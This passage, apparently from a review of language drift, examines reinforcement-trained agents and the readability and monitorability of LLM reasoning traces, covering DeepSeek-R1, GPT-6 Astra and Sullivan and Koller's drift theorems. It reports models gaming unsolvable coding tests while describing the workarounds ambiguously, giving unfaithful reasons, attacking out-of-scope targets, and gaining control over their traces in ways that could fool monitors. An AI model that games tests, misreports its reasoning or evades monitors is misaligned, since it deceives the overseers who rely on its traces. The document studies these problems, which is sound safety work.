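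The penalty may have improved the score partly because the other players in these tests were copies of the imitation policy, so it was accurate to expect them to play like humans. An agent that writes like a person gets no such advantage with a MultiWoz script. Cicero had both a language model that learned from people and a planner trained with a penalty for straying from human play.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) mentions research that tries to build agents compatible with people without using human data. That may be possible where good play doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, but it cannot work for vocabulary, because an agent can't deduce from the game that people call a hat "hat".

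### What has to come from people

If networks start from random weights and nothing in training distinguishes one word from another, agents are as likely to learn a given code as any version of it with the words swapped, as with the urn learners. With ten words for ten meanings, the chance that they match each word to its English meaning is at most 1 in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million. Agents therefore need some information about human usage to speak English reliably.

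Agents can keep speaking English without a supervised loss during reward training. Zhao and colleagues preserved the English in a frozen decoder, and He and colleagues preserved it in a collection of human sentences. Most of these experiments still used a supervised loss earlier, to train the decoder, the listener or the imitation policy on human examples. They are evidence against the claim that supervision must continue alongside the reward, but they don't show that agents can do without human examples.

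A human listener could in principle supply the information without any supervised loss, but slowly. If the speaker learns only whether each round succeeded, it gets at most one bit per round. Picking out one of the 10! codes takes about 22 bits. Matching 1,000 words to 1,000 meanings takes about 8,500 bits, so the speaker would need at least that many rounds with a person, not counting those needed for grammar. It is much easier to obtain this information from human text, which is why nearly all these systems start from it.

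How long the information about English lasts depends on whether reward training can overwrite it. Reward training cannot change a stored sentence or a frozen decoder, though it can change when the agent uses them. It can change the weights of a speaker that writes word by word, as it did in the Craigslist and MultiWoz experiments, even with a frozen partner or no partner. A large language model that learns from human text and then trains only on whether its answers are correct is similar, because the second stage updates the weights that store its knowledge of English.

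## Readability of reasoning traces in large models

Unlike the haggling and travel-booking agents, which wrote to a partner or a script, a large language model that works through a problem before answering writes mainly to itself. Developers train this *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and nothing scores the wording that led to it. Readability matters because people read traces to find out how a model reached its answer, and developers use other models to scan them for misconduct.

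### The trace as a message to oneself

The model is the speaker when it writes the trace and the listener when it reads it back to produce an answer. Both roles use the same weights, so every update changes them together, and a developer cannot freeze one while the other learns. If the model came to both write and read "punk" as "child", its answers would be as good as before. The foraging agents that practised with copies of themselves learned to understand the code they spoke, and a reasoning model likewise practises only with itself.

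In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes two reasoning models and the policy-gradient method it used for both, GRPO. The model writes 16 traces for each question, each with an answer, and each gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 traces end in the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The correct traces then get an advantage of 1.73 and the incorrect ones −0.58. Every token in a correct trace, including any stray Chinese word, gets the same advantage of 1.73.

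The comparison with two agents is limited because the listener in a signalling game sees only the message, whereas a model reading its own trace can still see the question. If the question is easy, the model may not need the trace, and the words could then turn into anything, including text that carries no information and so isn't a code. The model also does calculations it never writes down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to estimate how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words.

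On a hard question, the trace holds intermediate results that the model needs later, and garbling one can lead to a wrong answer. Task reward therefore favors keeping the trace usable. The model starts out using ordinary language because it first learned from human text, but the trace only has to be usable by this particular network. The network may be able to reconstruct a step from two words that would mean little to anyone else, even if both words keep their usual meanings.

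### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

A trace can be easy to read and still mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) argues that a model's written reasons are neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting the model. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. It is *monitorable* if a monitor, usually another model, can use it to detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test.

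A model might choose answer B because of a hint in the question, but write in perfect English that it did so after weighing the evidence. This trace is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor looking for the hint's influence would probably miss it. By contrast, a trace that reads "tests hard, fake output instead" is in poor English, but a monitor would easily understand it.

Monitors can also do well with incomplete traces. The *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes tests in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Language drift makes traces less legible, but it makes them less monitorable only if the monitor can no longer follow their meaning.

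### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its mixed languages

R1-Zero, the first of DeepSeek's two models, is close to a pure case of training on task reward. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of supervised examples and started from a base model that had learned to continue text. R1-Zero received two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for placing its working between designated markers, and neither depended on the language the working was in.

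R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew much longer, and the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. DeepSeek also found the traces hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model's training text, which was in several languages, especially English and Chinese. The reward did not discourage mixing, because the model could process both languages. The mixing alone does not prove that the model's language drifted during reward training, since the base model may already have mixed languages.

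A smaller experiment provides better evidence. DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same supervised examples as R1, the second of its two models, and trained it by reinforcement learning with and without an added reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek's model mixed languages more and more as training went on unless it was also rewarded for language consistency, which then held steady. With this reward, the model did about as well on maths but slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek accepted the weaker coding performance for the sake of readability.

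The lower coding score might mean that switching languages helps a model reason, perhaps because the most convenient term for a step is sometimes in the other language. It might also mean that any additional reward competes with the reward for correct answers, or the difference might be noise. One comparison on one small model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The language reward's effect is uneven because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and one trace in a group of 16 is 5% Chinese while the others are entirely in English. If eight answers are right, including the one with Chinese, that trace has an advantage of 0.91, compared with 1.01 for the other correct ones, so training still makes its Chinese words more likely. If all 16 answers are right, the traces differ only in language reward, and the one with Chinese has an advantage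 of −3.87. The reward therefore discourages mixing most strongly on problems the model can already solve.

The formula also does not account for what words mean. A trace that used "punk" for "child" throughout, or even a list of English words in random order, would get the maximum score. The reward can keep a model from switching languages, but it has no direct effect on semantic drift.

### The other safeguards in R1

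To build R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included traces from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning with the language reward, followed by another round of supervised training and a final round of reinforcement learning.

This resembles seeded iterated learning, with R1-Zero as the teacher and R1 as the student, except that people corrected the teacher's oddities.

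DeepSeek still saw frequent language mixing in the final round, particularly when prompts were in several languages, and it kept the language reward. It also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7, which makes a model favour likelier words, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text at this stage.

A model's reasoning may still drift from natural language even if developers train it to write answers that users can understand, because that training may reward only the answers. In the final round of training, DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness but scored only the final summary, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. This reward may still have affected the reasoning trace indirectly, because the same weights produce both the trace and the summary.

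### A KL penalty with a moving reference

R1-Zero's training also included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the 10,400 steps of training used 26 reference models, and only the first was the original base model.

Suppose the model moves 20 nats per trace away from its current reference in 400 steps. The penalty is then 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, compared with an advantage of 1.73 for a correct trace in the earlier example. The penalty returns to zero when the current model becomes the new reference. Unlike a fixed reference, which would keep penalizing the model for its whole distance from the starting point, a moving reference only penalizes fast changes more than slow ones. The model can therefore end up far from human text without ever incurring a large penalty.

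GRPO also caps how far the updates from one batch can raise the probability of an output. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek let a probability grow elevenfold before the cap took effect. DeepSeek found that a tighter cap could hurt performance by cutting off learning for many tokens.

DeepSeek used the same penalty weight and replacement schedule for R1's first round. A training recipe can therefore include a KL penalty and still do little to prevent drift. How much the penalty helps depends on its weight and how often the reference model is replaced.

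### Shorthand that people already use

DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2, with a language reward and a length penalty, but its traces still contain clipped phrases and occasional Chinese. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examined the model's traces on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model mostly writes full sentences early in a trace, but later drops verbs and the spaces after commas.

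The model's shorthand often doesn't save tokens, as it should if the length penalty had led the model to invent a more compact code. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each short form takes two tokens, while the full word takes one. A longer passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the full words restored. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write hurried notes.

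The Chinese text in the traces may have a similar origin. Most of it makes sense in context, such as the phrase for "at least". 1a3orn compares it to the notes of someone who speaks both languages and is thinking quickly. One trace contains a typical human typing error. Many people type Chinese by spelling out its sounds on an English keyboard, and they can easily pick the wrong one of two characters that sound alike. Since a model doesn't type, it probably learned the error from human text.

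The evidence is informal, and the author chose the examples from one kind of puzzle, but anyone can check the token counts. It weakens the idea that these models are inventing a more efficient language, but their language could drift without becoming more efficient. In the comments, 1a3orn agrees that drift is a separate possibility that the essay doesn't argue against, but considers it unlikely. Human shorthand can also be hard to follow, and one commenter compares the traces to personal notes that nobody else could read.

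### Strange words in OpenAI's traces

Hurried note-taking is a less convincing explanation for some of OpenAI's models. A commenter on the essay points out that METR's published excerpts from the reasoning traces of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include odd uses of words such as "marinade" and "illusions". The excerpts show that this odd usage occurs, but not how common it is. The traces were evidently still useful, because METR based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on an analysis of them.

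Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that 0.55% of tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning traces were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The findings appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. According to a longer quotation in the comments on 1a3orn's essay, the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones and were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops.

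In the same comments, participants argue at length about what reward training does to traces if developers take no steps to keep them readable. One, who has worked on research into OpenAI's traces, argues that words shift in meaning by default. On this view, other companies' models write readable traces because their training targeted readability. Another replies that models from many developers, including some more capable than OpenAI's o3, write something close to ordinary English, and that a good starting point might be enough to keep them writing that way.

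The participants agree that o3's worst repetitions of odd words didn't come from reinforcement learning. The first participant says the repetitions seem to come mostly from later safety training, which included supervised training on reasoning traces. If so, supervised training doesn't automatically make traces more readable, and the choice of examples matters.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because they rarely know how a model's traces were trained. The second participant gives Anthropic's Claude models as an example. Anthropic reportedly scored traces directly during reinforcement learning until Claude 4.5. Later models skipped this training but learned from earlier models' traces before their own reinforcement learning. Anthropic also accidentally showed the traces of several recent models to the system that assigned rewards, in some fraction of practice runs. Readable traces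 from these models are therefore weak evidence about training on task reward alone. Controlled experiments, such as the one in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, avoid this problem.

### Whether a weaker model can follow the trace

Researchers have usually measured legibility by asking people or a capable AI model to judge it. For example, Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito object that such judgments may not apply to weaker models, which developers might want to use as cheap monitors.

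They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They then gave a small model longer and longer opening parts of a trace that had led to a correct answer, up to the whole trace, and asked it to finish the problem each time. The small model's average accuracy over these lengths is the trace's *transfer utility*. The table gives the results for seven of the 12 models, where rank 1 means the most accurate model, the highest transfer utility or the shortest traces.

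| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | Transfer rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, traces from the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the four most accurate models and rank first and third for transfer. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer. The overall ranks of the 12 models give only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. Trace length correlates more strongly with transfer (0.68), although the ranking stays fairly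 similar after adjusting for it.

Transfer utility mainly measures how fully a trace spells out its steps. GPT-OSS-120B could write good English and still score badly by leaving steps out, so a low score alone is not evidence of drift from natural language. The test also used only problems that all the large models had solved, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the hardest problems, on which traces might be less readable.

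Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether traces were correct. In maths, the small models raised fewer false alarms about traces from models with high transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. In graduate-level science, this correlation disappeared for planted errors after adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that the small models lacked the knowledge to check the facts, and that a clearer trace wouldn't supply that knowledge.

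Among correct traces, Roytburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between transfer utility and the scores given by three existing reward models. Two of these models had learned from people's choices between answers, and the third scored individual steps. Adding such a reward model to training would therefore probably not encourage a model to show more of its working.

### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

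OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In these tests, Astra performs a task and Sol, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. Sol sees only Astra's reasoning trace, only its actions, or everything.

Most of the decrease comes from Astra's shorter traces rather than their wording. These traces often leave out the evidence the monitor needs, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, most of the gap disappeared. Astra can also complete longer tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of these tasks may have grown about tenfold.

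On two tests, the gap remained even for long traces. One test consists of health questions, to which OpenAI added a patient's opinion to see whether it would influence the answers. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like independent reasons for them. This is a loss of faithfulness, which can occur even when the sentences are clear.

Another test used coding tasks that could not be completed honestly. Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol more explicitly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI considers Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, though not necessarily a deliberate attempt to hide anything. This is the Astra finding closest to pragmatic drift, because the description may be literally correct and still mislead a reader. OpenAI does not show that reward training caused this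 wording.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the traces. Even so, Astra got better during reinforcement learning at controlling properties of its trace when told to. OpenAI had not seen this in earlier models and is still investigating it. This ability could help a model mislead a monitor in fluent English. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that Astra can't yet hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary-looking text about something else.

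Astra's traces can still reveal much about its behavior. In simulated hacking exercises, the AI Security Institute examined a set of runs in which Astra was especially likely to attack targets outside the permitted scope. In every run, the trace showed Astra considering what was in scope, and Astra often attacked anyway.

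## Proofs that bound drift, and the price of a bound

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University combine a controlled experiment with three theorems about how far a model's language can drift. They prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift, that supervised training does not, and that any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. If the third result holds in practice, developers will have to give up some capability to keep traces readable.

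### How Sullivan and Koller define drift

A model receives a question and writes a trace followed by an answer. Sullivan and Koller compare its probabilities for these trace-and-answer pairs with P, the distribution of what people would write:

drift = average over questions of KL(P ‖ model)

This is the forward divergence. Nobody can calculate P, so the proofs treat it as fixed but unknown.

They define a supervised training run as any sequence of models in which the cross-entropy on the training distribution never rises, and an RLVR run as any sequence in which the average reward, the probability of the right answer, never falls. Neither definition involves gradients, samples or step sizes. The proofs also assume that texts have a maximum length and that the training data, the models and P all give every possible text a nonzero probability.

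### Unlimited drift under RLVR

For each question, take the trace that people are least likely to write, and imagine a model that always writes this trace and then the right answer. Its reward is perfect. Now mix it with the model at the start of training:

mixed model = 1/(n + 1) × starting model + n/(n + 1) × strange model

The mixture earns at least as much reward as the starting model for every n, so moving from that model to the mixture counts as an RLVR run. As n grows, the probability of every trace except the strange one shrinks toward zero, and the drift grows without limit.

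Human traces keep at least 1/(n + 1) of their original probability, so the drift rises by at most log(n + 1). If a mixture behaves like the starting model on one question in a million, its drift is at most 13.8 nats greater than that model's.

The theorem shows that such runs exist, not that any algorithm produces them. A run in which the reward rises and every trace stays in plain English meets the same definition. Policy gradient would be unlikely to find the model in the proof, because it reinforces only what the model being trained samples, and that model would almost never sample the strangest trace. The model in the proof also doesn't need that trace, since it gives the right answer whatever the trace contains. A model that needs its trace to reach the answer has fewer options, though it could still relabel its words consistently.

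Sullivan and Koller write that RLVR allows drift to arise but does not in itself cause it. Their first theorem formalizes the claim that agents trained on task reward need not keep to natural language.

### A finite limit for supervised training

In a supervised run, the cross-entropy never rises above its starting value, which limits how improbable the model can make typical training texts. The training data give some probability to everything people write, so the limit also applies to human text. The 1/λ bound on a supervised likelihood term follows from similar reasoning.

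The limit in the proof is finite but can be too large to rule out anything in practice. It grows with the largest ratio, over all texts, between the probability that people would produce a text and the probability of that text under the training data. Suppose each word of one 100-word trace is twice as likely to come from people as it is under the training data. The ratio for that trace is then 2^100, or about 10^30, and the limit would be of that order.

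Drift also has a finite limit when a supervised model learns to imitate a private code instead of English, because the code is a fixed distance from human language. A supervised model's readability therefore depends on what it imitates. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. Real supervised training can also break the condition in their definition, because a model that overfits a small data set can get worse at predicting new text from the same source.

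### Why any cap lowers the best reward

The third theorem is that for every cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward. A perfect model always gives the right answer. People sometimes give other answers, to which this model assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite. The best model under a finite cap is therefore imperfect, and mixing in a little of the perfect model raises its reward. The mixture must exceed the cap, because no model within the cap gets a higher reward than the best one, but its drift is finite, so some looser cap allows it.

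This proof doesn't depend on the wording of the trace. Suppose that people always write the same English trace for a question and then give the right answer 90% of the time. A model writes that trace too, but gets the answer wrong with probability e. Its drift is

0.9 × log(0.9 / (1 − e)) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / e)

| Model's error rate | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 10% (same as people) | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
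| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 1.06 |
| One in a trillion | 2.44 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.23 nats of drift. Drift therefore grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though every word is English, because certainty about the answer counts as language drift under this definition.

In the same example, capping drift at 1.06 nats reduces the reward by only one millionth. A cap reduces the reward more on questions that people usually get wrong. If people gave the right answer only 10% of the time, a model with a 1% error rate would already have drifted by 3.8 nats. Sullivan and Koller say that the steepness of the trade-off probably depends on the task and that their theorem doesn't establish it.

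The trade-off also depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose a model produces only the trace-and-answer pairs that people get right, in the same proportions as people do. It earns the full reward. If people succeed with probability s, the model's reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ P), is log(1/s), which is 0.11 nats when people succeed 90% of the time and 6.9 nats when they succeed once in a thousand attempts. A cap above this value still allows the full reward. KL penalties normally use the reverse direction, with a reference model in place of P.

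### Measuring only the trace

The drift in the definition is the sum of two parts:

drift = KL(human traces ‖ model's traces) + average KL(human answers after a trace ‖ model's answers after it)

In the example, the first part is zero and all the drift comes from the second. If a developer capped only the first part, a model could write traces exactly as people do and always add the right answer. It would earn the full reward with no drift in the capped part, so the formal trade-off would disappear.

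Sullivan and Koller reply that a model whose answers change while its traces stay the same has still undergone language drift. They consider a task where most human traces lead to wrong answers. A model that wrote such traces but gave right answers would be pairing faulty reasoning with correct conclusions. They conclude that the traces would no longer mean to the model what they mean to people.

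In that case, the readable trace would mislead a monitor. The model might have given the words new meanings, or it might be computing the answer internally without using the trace, which would make the trace unfaithful. But the reply is less convincing when people reason correctly and then sometimes make a slip in the final answer, because a model that avoids the slip hasn't changed what the reasoning means.

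On hard problems, a model could also write the correct solutions that people write only rarely. The definition counts this as drift because the model no longer makes people's usual mistakes, but an expert could still read every line. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't both outperform people and match their full distribution of traces and answers, but it doesn't show that the better model has to be hard to read.

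### Three small models and school maths

Sullivan and Koller used GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems with worked solutions, to train three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained each model to imitate the worked solutions and, separately, by RLVR with a reward only for the right final answer. After searching for good settings, they trained each combination of model and method with five random seeds, which made 30 runs.

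The base models often answered the question and then went on to invent and answer new ones. The reward scored only the last answer in the output, so an output could be marked wrong even though the model had solved the problem. The first two columns of the table separate the outputs whose first of several answers was right from those whose last or only answer was right.

| Model | Base: only first answer counted | Base: last answer right | After RLVR | After supervised training |
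|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

About two-thirds of Qwen's gain from RLVR could come just from learning to stop after its first answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to get better at solving the problems.

To measure legibility, the researchers adapted the partial-trace test that Roytburg and colleagues used. They cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through, and had three small instruction-trained models read the partial traces and guess the original model's answer. The readers didn't see the question, so they had to rely on the trace. A guess counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same base model with the same training method.

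The next table gives the legibility of RLVR traces minus that of supervised traces, measured as the area between the two curves. Negative numbers mean the RLVR traces were harder to follow. Because accuracy might affect legibility, the researchers also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| Readers | Checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | Most accurate | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
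| Outside models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Sibling runs | Most accurate | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Sibling runs | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Llama's and Gemma's traces were less legible after RLVR than after supervised training, both to outside models and to sibling runs. Qwen's traces were about equally legible to outside models after either kind of training, and more legible to sibling runs after RLVR.

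The comparison doesn't include the base models' traces. Supervised training taught the models to write like the worked solutions, so part of the gap may exist because the supervised models improved, not because the others got worse. The test also penalises a trace that reaches the important calculation late. In one example, the supervised Llama solves a problem about shoes in two short lines, while the RLVR version first restates much of the question. Both traces are in English, but half of the longer one reveals less about the answer than half of the shorter one.

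Some of the sample traces do contain strange reasoning. In one problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and a girl has 2 fewer. Llama after RLVR calculates her total as "2 - 25 = 23", which gives the right answer but puts the numbers in the wrong order. Gemma after supervised training makes the same kind of error in another example, writing "10 - 15 = 5", so RLVR isn't needed to produce it.

Sullivan and Koller take the results for sibling runs as evidence that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction. The symmetry between codes would lead us to expect this, and if so, a model with the same training might be a poor monitor. However, a trace that simply gives less information would also be harder for every reader to understand, including sibling runs. Better evidence for private codes would be a run that could decode its own odd wording when its siblings could not.

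The researchers checked that the models used their traces. Replacing a trace with one of similar length from a different question made the original answer less likely in every group of runs. The average drop was between 0.59 and 0.69 for the Llama RLVR runs they report. It was only 0.05 for one supervised Gemma run in the similar-accuracy comparison, so that model made little use of its trace.

The paper's stated limitations are that it uses small models and a single data set and doesn't test the third theorem experimentally. The drift in its experiments is also much milder than in the strangest published traces from commercial models.

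### Why reinforcement learning can stay close to the base model

An earlier result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

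The best predictor of how much a model forgot was KL(base model ‖ trained model), measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy problem with images of digits. Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift has the same form, with human language in place of the base model.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to where the training examples come from. Reinforcement learning here is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from its own current outputs, while supervised training pulls it toward outputs from elsewhere. They tested this with an on-policy method that learned only from right answers and an offline method that learned from both right and wrong ones. Models trained on-policy stayed close to the base model, as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning, while models trained offline moved away, as they did with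 supervised training. In the toy problem, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Keeping only a model's successful outputs, in their original proportions, gives a new distribution. Of all distributions that always succeed, this one has the smallest reverse divergence from the model. When the reward is 0 or 1, a policy-gradient update pulls the model toward it. The paper builds on this to prove that, under certain conditions, repeated updates end at the successful policy closest to the starting one.

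The conditions are hard to meet. The possible policies must form a kind of family that neural networks generally don't form, and the updates must come close enough to completing each move that their total error is finite. A small gradient step doesn't come that close. In the earlier example, where "child" has probability 0.4 and "kid" 0.2, the closest successful policy would keep the odds at 2 to 1, but one exact update with a step size of 0.5 moves them to about 2.08 to 1. Training therefore doesn't stop at the closest successful policy, but if the more common word is the ordinary English one, this narrows the speaker's English rather than making it stranger.

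In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba found a similar closeness between a larger, 32-billion-parameter base model and versions of it trained by RLVR. Next-token probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in the traces, even with a training method that had no KL penalty. With a more restrictive method, the share was over 98%, while supervised training changed the probabilities more widely. Where they did change, RLVR mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

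Inserting a small fraction of the RLVR model's tokens into the base model's text recovered the gains in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the RLVR model's text removed them. A model can thus stay close to its base on average while a few changes account for most of the improvement.

The two papers are compatible, partly because they measure distance from different starting points. Shenfeld and colleagues took their supervised examples from DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry, so supervised training moved their model toward another model's style. Sullivan and Koller's supervised models imitated GSM8K's worked solutions. Supervised training can take a model further from its base while bringing it closer to human text.

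Forgetting is also a different outcome from illegibility, and distance doesn't always predict even forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise finds that supervised training causes more forgetting, but it gives a simplified example in which the order reverses when the initial policy has a single peak. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models moved almost exactly the same distance from their starting point by another measure, yet one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

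### Whether the task is new to the model

Sullivan and Koller propose that whether a model drifts from ordinary language depends on how novel the task is. If the base model can already solve the task, training only has to make its good solutions more common, which is called *behaviour sharpening*. The closest solution is then likely to be in ordinary language. If the model has to discover a new way of reasoning, the reward doesn't constrain how that reasoning is worded, so new language may develop along with it.

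The results fit this hypothesis, since Qwen had the most ability to draw out and was the only model whose traces stayed at least as legible as with supervised training. The amount of change required doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen had the highest minimum. Its rise from 20% to 79% on the scored answer requires a reverse divergence of at least 0.8 nats, compared with about 0.4 for Llama's improvement and 0.2 for Gemma's. But Qwen could make much of that change by learning to stop, without changing how it wrote solutions.

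But the test of novelty is rough because it is based on whether the base model gave the right answer in one output, while RLVR sampled 64 or 128 outputs per question. If a model solves a question only 2% of the time, about 73% of groups of 64 will still contain a success for training to reinforce. Some of Llama's improvement could therefore be sharpening too. The only model classed as mainly sharpening was also the largest and most accurate of the three, so size or accuracy might explain the difference instead of novelty. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would separate these explanations.

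*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a much larger model that is at least consistent with the hypothesis. The ARC Prize Foundation observed that when GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar puzzle games, it plans its moves in an algebraic shorthand it invented. The observation doesn't show what in Astra's training led to the shorthand, or whether Astra would play worse in plain English.

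### Constraints that raised the score

DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered a small model's coding score. Sullivan and Koller suggest that their third theorem may explain this, but the theorem doesn't predict it, because it concerns the best possible model and DeepSeek's was far from perfect. They also point out that bilingual people mix languages, so it is unclear how much of the model's mixing counts as drift.

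Jose's study of illegible traces provides more direct evidence that strange wording can be useful. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing the illegible parts in that study considerably lowered performance. The models were evidently using those passages, though readable passages with the same content might have worked as well.

In several experiments, keeping a model near its starting point raised its score, which suggests that readable language does not always reduce reward. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) trained a model to reason about images and text. With a KL penalty of weight 0.005, the model averaged 55.1 over five benchmarks, compared with 52.9 without it, and scored higher on all five. Without the penalty, the training reward collapsed after step 300 and response length fluctuated wildly.

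The penalty also helped on questions the model could already answer. When every sampled answer is right, all the advantages are zero and the task reward provides no training signal, but the KL penalty still penalizes drift. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed these easy questions from training.

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that the penalty's weight matters. It applied the penalty to tokens the model was already fairly certain about. On a coding benchmark, the model scored 26.6 with no penalty, 29.4 with a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with a weight of 0.005. Without the penalty, the model learned faster at first but became repetitive.

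These results are compatible with the third theorem, which concerns the best attainable reward. A cap rules out some models, so it can never raise that maximum. But training doesn't reach the maximum, and a constraint can help it find a better model among those that remain. Llama ended at 23% on GSM8K with no cap on its drift, so the training limited its score. Similarly, in the French-to-German game, agents with extra rewards for good English also produced better German.

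The KL experiments measure how much task reward is lost by keeping a model close to its base. This isn't the same as the reward lost by keeping its writing readable, since a model can also move away from its base by writing clearer English.

A fixed penalty can also hinder learning more as training continues. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the reverse divergence caps performance by preventing models from exploring solutions that the reference model would hardly ever write. In long training runs, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a KL penalty kept training stable but increasingly dominated the loss, which left the model little room to learn. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

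Sullivan and Koller's evidence that RLVR can produce new behaviour comes from ProRL, a method for prolonged training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL uses the same kind of reset, so its penalty didn't limit the models' total drift.

### Writing with a weaker partner

Developers can also encourage readable traces by making a weaker model continue them. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), the model being trained, called the *senior*, takes turns writing each solution with a frozen, weaker *junior*. If the senior uses wording that the junior can't continue, the solution is more likely to fail and lose the reward. The junior has the same effect as a frozen listener, except that it also writes part of the solution.

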